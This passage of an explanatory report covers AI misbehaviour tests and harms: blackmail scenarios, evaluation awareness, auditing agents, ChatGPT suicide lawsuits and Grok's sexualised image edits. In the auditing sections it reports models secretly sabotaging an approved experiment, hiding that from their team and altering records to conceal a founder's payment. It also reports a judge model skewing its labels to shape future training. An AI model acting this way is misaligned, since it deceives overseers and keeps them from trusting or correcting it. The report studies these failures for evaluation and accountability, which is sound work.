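| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than would be expected from repeated chances to make a harmful choice at a constant rate. The calculation probably overstates the effect of repetition, since an agent that has refused once in a scenario is likely to refuse again. For some models, over 90% of harmful choices came immediately after a message, which is also some direct evidence that the messages mattered. Sending a second group of agents 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

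### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the follow-up study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*. If suspicion makes a model behave better, tests will underestimate how often it blackmails. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of its runs, and blackmails in 10% of those runs and 60% of the rest. The tester would measure 35%, but the rate in real use, where nothing arouses suspicion, would be 60%.

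That conclusion is uncertain because the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A version of the scenario that seems real may also present a stronger threat, and a model that has already chosen blackmail may be less likely to write about tests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a test overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use, if the model treats the scenario as a game and plays along. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested. Behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. The tester may not know whether the mapped boundary of the behaviour is too wide or too narrow.

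A model may recognise a test without saying so, so discarding the runs in which it mentions one can leave in others where it recognised the test. Asking it afterwards doesn't reveal what it recognised while it was answering. One experimental approach is to train a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it takes a conversation to be an evaluation. The hints then show when the model has recognised a test without saying so, but ordinary models have no such marker.

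### Training the behaviour away

Anthropic first tried to fix the behaviour by training on close copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that declined the unethical option. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

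| Training data | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Close copies, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Close copies, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice in a chat without tools. This data looked much less like the test, yet it matched the results of a set of close copies 28 times its size. The model trained on it also did best on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the close copies lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not do so on measures kept out of training.

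The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on close copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. A deployer comparing these models on the blackmail test alone would see almost no difference.

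Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a summary of the research, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test. Haiku 4.5 is the other released model that Anthropic trained on close copies of the test, so its score is weak evidence about how it behaves in other situations. Later models may also have read about the test. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments because the training text for both was collected before Anthropic published its account of the scenario. A newer model that recognises the story could get a perfect score without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety in all situations.

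The researchers attribute the original failure to a model falling back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Deployers often rename an assistant, so a developer who tests it only under its original name may be testing the safest version.

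### Auditing agents

Developers use auditing agents to look beyond the known scenario. Like Bloom, these agents simulate the people and tools around the target model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an open-source auditing agent, to search for new failures, then ran each scenario they had found 20 times on each model. A second model judged the transcripts.

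In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has already approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both told the team. In another scenario, a company founder wants help to conceal a payment to himself. In 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 altered or created records that could hide evidence, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in none.

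Both Claude models came after Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's claim of a perfect blackmail score covers them. Despite that score, they evidently still took unauthorised action or helped with fraud in other scenarios. But Lynch and colleagues did not run Opus 4 in the new scenarios, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the improvement carried over. They also caution against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenarios on only some of the models.

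In 12 of its 20 runs of the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so it was not noticeably more careful when it suspected a test. With so few runs, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The judge's labels can also depend on their stated consequences for future models. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered that Sonnet had complied in 85.6% of cases. The error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead. Petri's auditor showed the same pattern when asked for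 a label at the end of an audit.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to label the transcript. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors, though the transcripts concerned values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. A developer can reduce the risk by not telling the judge what the labels are for and by having another company's model check a sample.

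### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Anthropic itself said it had deliberately built scenarios in which the models had no other way to achieve their goals. Critics cited by Järviniemi and colleagues call much of this research anecdotal and say it lacks proper controls. A determined tester might be able to push a model into almost any behaviour. If so, the blackmail would be weak evidence of self-preservation in particular.

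More realistic tests give this objection some support. Jannes Elstner summarises a 2026 study that tested agents in four realistic settings where they could scheme. Without special prompting, the rates of scheming were close to zero, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Instructions written to encourage scheming could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real products rarely did. The 96% blackmail rate for Opus 4 is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

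Another version of the objection is that the models were only playing an evil AI. The Next Web (2026) replies that the person threatened suffers the same harm either way. That addresses the point about motives but not the point about how often models blackmail people.

Rare situations do occur when many people use agents. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The contrived blackmail test also led Anthropic to find a gap in its safety training that affected agents in general. Unusual scenarios can reveal a cause of harmful behaviour that also matters in other situations, even when the rate of that behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its rate in ordinary use.

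The study that Elstner summarises also found that removing a single tool could cut the scheming rate from 59% to 7%. The rate therefore depends on product decisions that may seem unrelated to safety and that a deployer may make after the developer has finished testing.

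## ChatGPT and conversations about suicide: the developer's tests and the lawsuits

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI was testing how ChatGPT answered questions about suicide. Families have since sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or assisted their relatives' suicides, in some cases after months of conversation. OpenAI's documents give a rough record of what it knew and when. This matters because liability in American law often depends on what a company knew or could have known.

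### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

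Before release, automated tests found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A trial that records whether people like an answer is also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, since people often like being agreed with.

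In an early explanation, OpenAI said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

According to the same post, the safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this use had not been a primary focus. Tests designed around malicious users may miss the harm done when the model agrees too readily with a vulnerable user.

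OpenAI promised to treat such behavioural faults as reasons to block a release. Its openness has also given plaintiffs material to use against it. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder sued the company over a suicide attempt, and his complaint quotes the sycophancy post, according to *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026).

### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

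Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, before the sycophantic update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. The same day, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

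OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, a separate layer of software meant to block harmful replies, had sometimes let these replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

A long conversation carries more risk even if the model does not degrade, because it contains more replies. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 1,000 replies has a 63% chance. If the chance per reply is 0.3%, the chance for 1,000 replies rises to 95%.

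OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions in August 2025. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT switches models message by message, and only temporarily. The fix therefore depends on recognising sensitive messages, which can look harmless unless the system considers the earlier ones.

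### What the later tests measured

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and published test results for it later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It published another set of results in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The figures on suicide and self-harm are as follows.

| Published | Test | Result |
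|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations, scored by software | 91% of responses acceptable, up from 77% for the August version |
| October 2025 | Clinicians' ratings of 630 responses in difficult conversations | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | Difficult long conversations | More than 95% reliability |
| October 2025 | Real conversations | An estimated 65% fewer undesired answers |
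| May 2026 | Long conversations in which the risk became clearer over time | Safe responses improved by 50% |
| May 2026 | Risk that emerged across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe responses improved by 39% |

OpenAI had presented the August version of GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement on GPT-4o. On the October test, nearly one in four of its answers fell short, compared with 9% for the new version. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

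The figure of more than 95% is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not say whether it refers to replies or to whole conversations. If 95% of conversations were free of failures, one in twenty contained a failure. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

OpenAI gives no absolute rates for May 2026, but the improvements allow a rough limit. A success rate that rises by 50% cannot have started above 67%, since the new rate would then exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the 39% improvement must have started from 72% or less. On this reading, the model had failed in at least a third of the long test conversations before the update, seven months after OpenAI reported reliability above 95%. (If OpenAI meant that the number of failures fell by half, there is no such limit.)

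These results need not conflict, because the tests covered different situations. The October test of long conversations included people asking for instructions for self-harm. The May tests used requests that might look harmless unless the model connected them with earlier signs of distress. Despite the high score, the October test largely did not measure how the model handled such requests.

In the May update, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

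An October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card uses a narrower measure. It compares the August and October versions of the model by the share of answers that language models judged to comply with OpenAI's content policies. A model can score well on this measure and still respond poorly, because an answer can avoid all prohibited content without helping a person in danger. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm before each release, and said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

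Experts do not always agree on what good care is. The clinicians who assessed responses for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases.

### Tests by independent researchers

McBain and colleagues examined how chatbots respond to questions about suicide that carry different levels of risk. Their study, led by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was published in Psychiatric Services in August 2025. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions on a five-step scale, from very low to very high risk. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded, for all 9,000 responses, whether the chatbot answered directly.

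The chatbots matched the clinicians at the two ends of the scale. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk directly, and none of the three ever gave a direct answer to a question with very high risk. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels of risk.

Direct answers are not always harmful, and refusals can leave people without useful information. The study therefore found an unclear boundary between the two but did not measure the harm caused by either. It also asked each question separately, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over a conversation.

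In a newer test, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October 2026. Its testers used more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or other resource in 25% of cases, according to an Oregon lawsuit complaint quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). That is at least 50 failures. Offering a resource is only part of a good response, since the WeirdChat reply included a crisis line but also encouraged suicide.

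### Whether a chatbot is a product

Most of the lawsuits combine negligence and strict product liability claims. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show only that a defect in the product caused the harm, however careful the company was.

Strict liability traditionally applies to products but not to services. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls this framing potentially decisive. It could decide the strict liability claims, but OpenAI would still have to answer the negligence claims, because negligence applies to services too.

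The best-known ruling on this point came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of her son. The company argued that the app was a service, but a federal court in Florida treated it as a product because Garcia attributed the harm to defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

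Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling resolved. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies that face such claims, treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. The court decided only whether the claims could go forward, and at that stage it had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The ruling, from a federal trial court in Florida, also does not bind the California state courts where the Raines and others have sued OpenAI.

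The ruling kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case along with the developer. According to Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families in these cases, the court accepted that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google helped to launch and sustain Character.AI and knew of its dangers.

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment. The court let it invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, has so far played a smaller part. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many of the first cases rest on legal theories that do not depend on it.

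Courts have found it easier to separate design from content on social media. In June 2026, a California court upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The court found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Instagram's users write the posts and the company designs the feed, whereas a chatbot's design produces the words. Section 230 is therefore a weaker defence for a chatbot's developer, but a claim about the chatbot's design is also harder to separate from a claim about speech.

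### Defects, warnings and misuse

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it does not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. California courts reserve this test for cases that can be decided from everyday experience. The Raines rely on it, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They could argue that someone who receives a hotline number on the first day would not expect the safeguards to weaken after weeks of conversation. OpenAI could reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model behaves after hundreds of messages.

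Under the second test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the harm, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiffs can point to alternatives such as ending a dangerous conversation or alerting a parent, and OpenAI has since introduced some measures of this kind. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 450 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. Ending every flagged conversation would therefore cut off many people who were in no danger, although a gentler response, such as switching to a more careful model, would disrupt them much less.

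A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that the company knew about, or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability by not testing if a reasonable search would have revealed the danger. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference, which is difficult if the user was a teenager in crisis. A warning to parents might have been more likely to help.

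In California, misuse is a complete defence for the company only when it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extreme misuse may only reduce the damages.

Causation may be the hardest issue. A plaintiff must show that the company's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the death. Courts have traditionally been reluctant, with exceptions, to hold others responsible for a suicide because they often treat it as the person's own independent act. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. A high elicitation probability also does not show how a harmful answer affects the reader.

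OpenAI's terms of use barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and prohibited its use for self-harm. These rules help OpenAI argue that such use was unauthorised, but they are weaker evidence that it was unforeseeable, because a company may forbid something because it expects people to do it. California law generally lets minors withdraw from contracts, and the state's courts are reluctant to enforce waivers of strict liability for consumer injuries in standard contracts.

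### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as claims for wrongful death and unfair competition.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Oregon's attorney general cites the case in his own lawsuit, alleging that Adam spoke of leaving a sign so that someone might stop him, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving one. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

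OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer, which Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes from NBC News, the company attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It also questions whether anything can be called the cause of his death. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

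Both accounts of the conversations could be partly true. A model can refer someone to a hotline 100 times and still give a harmful answer in the same months of conversation, the pattern OpenAI described in August 2025. The number of referrals does not show how serious the harmful answers were. But the referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time, and they may matter to a jury deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

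California has since combined the case with others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the lawyers who requested this in November 2025 described eight cases, five of them over deaths, including those of two minors. Unlike the Raines, four of the other families also rely on a state law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and argue that breaking it is itself evidence of negligence.

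The court in San Francisco now handles twelve cases together, and lawyers expect to add more. The order joined them because they raise common questions, but it did not decide who is right. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (November 2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant facts. This caution is fair because the families chose which messages to quote, and readers outside the case have not seen the full conversations.

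### Whether long conversations are an expected use

OpenAI's admission that a long conversation might start safely and later go wrong makes it harder to call such conversations unforeseeable. The company also reminded users to take breaks during long sessions, which shows that it expected some people to use ChatGPT for long periods.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share held for the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations. OpenAI therefore knows that this use will occur, even though it involves a small percentage of users.

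OpenAI's best reply in Adam's case is that its August statement does not prove it knew of the weakness in April, when he died. OpenAI published the statement more than four months after his death and said only that it had learned of the weakness "over time". The families will need internal documents or other evidence from before his death, or proof that reasonable testing would have revealed the problem. The sycophancy post, published in May, is evidence that OpenAI already tested answers about suicide, but it does not mention weaker safeguards in long conversations.

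A company can also argue that courts should not punish it for improving a product after an accident. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs as proof of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. A court might also treat the new safeguards that OpenAI announced differently from its description of how the old ones had failed.

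In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is relevant to whether OpenAI should have intervened in a particular conversation, but it is a weaker answer to a claim about design, because a carmaker can foresee that some drivers will crash without knowing which ones.

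The foreseeability defence is probably weakest for deaths after August 2025. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT moved over three months from his questions about Stoic philosophy to harmful ideas about life and death. They also allege that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and it failed to alert them.

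If the allegations are true, ChatGPT showed a weakness that OpenAI had publicly described almost eight months earlier. OpenAI could argue that it had acted on what it knew by retraining the model and testing it on long conversations. A family could answer that those tests left out conversations in which danger emerged gradually, the subject of the update OpenAI published three weeks after Mathias's death. A jury that accepted this answer would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to his death.

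CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that the parents in a separate case, over an accidental overdose, cite a California law that bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability on other grounds.

Publishing a weakness can therefore help plaintiffs, so a developer may decide it is safer not to look for one. The rule that a company must warn of risks it could have known about reduces the incentive not to look, but it is harder to prove what a company would have found if it had looked than to quote what it published.

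### The state lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such harms. Its claims included product liability and failure to warn. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. These eight states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, but each sued in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

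The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions as examples of harm. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using sycophancy to make people dependent on ChatGPT. These are allegations, like those in the private suits.

A family suing over a suicide has to prove a causal link between ChatGPT and the death, but a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can often seek penalties without proving that the deception caused a particular injury.

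Oregon went further on 17 November, suing for negligence and public nuisance as well as unfair trade practices. It seeks at least $2.035 billion for its own losses, an amount it would have to prove at trial. If it won, OpenAI would pay costs that now fall on the public, such as care for people its product had harmed. Oregon also alleges that until August 2026 children over 13 could open an account without confirming that a parent had agreed. If so, the parental permission rule in OpenAI's terms would matter less, because the company had not checked whether anyone followed it.

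In the deception cases, the August 2025 statement could help either side. OpenAI can cite it to show that it disclosed the weakness, while the states can compare it with the company's more reassuring claims and ask how many parents would have seen a post on OpenAI's website.

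## Grok's sexualised images: testing after a fix

Most of the people harmed by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were not using it, whereas most of those harmed in the ChatGPT cases were users. Since at least May 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI owns, had been asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie. By late December this had become a trend, and some people also asked for transparent clothes or sexual poses. Grok published the altered pictures in its replies. The women had not consented, and some of the pictures showed children.

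Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, according to age estimates by Google's Gemini model. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites another analysis, which counted as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period.

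According to the same article, Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes. The model therefore already had a limit, and most of these requests were within it.

### The restrictions of January 2026

xAI and X narrowed what Grok would do in several steps.

| Date | Restriction | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can have Grok make or edit images | Replies by Grok's account on X |
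| 14 January | No editing of real people's images to show them in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X, for all users including paying ones, worldwide |
| 14 January | No generation of such images | Places where they are illegal, which X did not list |
| January, no exact date given | No generating or viewing of images of real people in revealing clothing | The stand-alone Grok service |

The first step left the image-editing button inside X, and Grok's own app and website, open to everyone. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the 14 January announcement, which promised measures to stop "the Grok account" from allowing such edits. A reader of the headline could easily assume the restriction covered every way of using Grok.

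The last row comes from Ofcom, Britain's media regulator. Ofcom said in October that xAI had introduced this restriction in January, after the two had been in contact.

### The reporters' test

*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes a two-round test by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report, gives the results of both rounds.

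| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The reporters invented a story for each photograph. They told Grok that the photograph showed a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented, and sometimes that the person was shy or had survived abuse. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok complied, it had been warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of them, it had been told that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. The warnings therefore often failed, but finding out whether they made refusal more likely would require the refusal rates with and without them.

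The first round began on the day of the announcement, so xAI may not have finished introducing the restriction. That explanation is much weaker for the second round, which took place almost two weeks later and five days after Reuters first asked the company for comment. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3, even assuming the prompts were independent. Different prompts in the second round could also have changed the rate.

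Across both rounds, 24 prompts produced no sexualised image, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. A tester who counts every error as a refusal may conclude that a fix worked when the server was only overloaded.

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. If each received all 98 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, far below Grok's. The comparison suggests that xAI could have prevented most of these images with existing methods.

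### The X account and the stand-alone app

Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of sexualised images, but that the chatbot still made them on request. The restriction seems to have largely worked on the public account, which the announcement had named. But in late January, verified users could reportedly still make such images inside X, as could users of the stand-alone app and website. If so, the fix also had gaps inside X, where xAI had said it applied to everyone.

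Ofcom's account of the stand-alone service is hard to reconcile with these results. The restriction may have started after the reporters finished testing, applied only in some countries, or missed many requests. Ofcom reports that the company introduced the restriction, but does not say how often it fails.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank, in a mid-January analysis, found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the Grok content it examined. This is weaker evidence about the fix, because the restrictions concerned real people and a count of explicit images may include images of invented people.

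### What a test of a fix must include

A developer should first repeat the original inputs, many times each, and compare the results with those from before the change. Reuters did not run its test before the restrictions, so it could measure how often the behaviour still occurred but not how much the fix had reduced it. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 outputs without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. Even a fix that stopped 99% of 6,700 images an hour would leave 67 an hour, or about 1,600 a day.

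The test also needs to vary those inputs, with other clothes and poses, other languages, photographs of men and of groups, and requests spread over several messages. Anthropic's blackmail tests showed that training on close copies of a known failure can leave related failures in place. A filter that looks for particular words may have the same weakness.

Each route to the same model needs its own tests, because a filter on one route doesn't protect the others. Suppose a company offers an image model through a public account, an editing button, a private chat, an app and a website. With free and paid accounts in two countries, there are 20 combinations, so testing 300 outputs for each would take 6,000 tests. This is manageable for a company whose system produces thousands of images an hour. Changing the model could protect every route at once, but the tester would still have to check that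 each route uses the new version.

Finally, the tester should send harmless requests that ought to keep working. A system that refused to edit any photograph of a person would pass every test described so far, but it would also refuse to brighten a family portrait. Edits to clothing are harder to judge, because the same swimsuit picture may be harmless or abusive depending on whether the person agreed to it, which the photograph does not show. As worded, the restriction of 14 January also stops people from making such edits to pictures of themselves. xAI may reasonably have accepted that limitation, but a test should still measure it.

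The Reuters test covered many variations but no harmless requests. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, so the test does not show whether Grok's older refusals of nudity still worked.

Testing whether an AI system generates sexualised images of children is legally difficult because producing such an image can be a crime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that its ban on AI systems that generate such material should not prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. Without such a defence, a developer may have to use tests that stop before the model produces an image.

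### Whether users alone are responsible

At the start of January, X's Safety account posted that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In the post, X mentioned consequences only for users, though it did not explicitly deny having any responsibility itself.

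Users bear some of the blame because they choose the photograph and write the request. A lawyer told Reuters that people who create such images without consent can face prosecution in Britain. But Grok makes the image itself, rather than hosting one that a user uploaded. Three rival chatbots produced no images in response to the same requests, so the user's intention was not enough to cause the harm. Users can also be punished only after the image exists. X's warning covered only illegal content, so it would not help the woman in the picture in places where the law does not prohibit a bikini edit.

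xAI's own restrictions also weaken the case for blaming users alone, because they show that the company could reduce the harm without identifying or punishing anyone.

### When developer and deployer are the same firm

xAI trained Grok, ran the chatbot and owned the platform on which the pictures appeared. It could therefore read the public requests, change the model and add filters to each route, whereas these abilities are often split between two companies. It also had no separate deployer to share the blame with.

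British law nevertheless treated the platform and the stand-alone service differently. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that the Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect people in Britain from illegal content and to update their risk assessment before any significant change to the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the stand-alone service, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. Its investigation would therefore not cover an illegal picture that a user made in that service and never posted on X, even though the same company had built both the model and the service.

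### What the authorities had done by December

By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional decision. It had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, and X then corrected the problem. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had also blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the stand-alone service.

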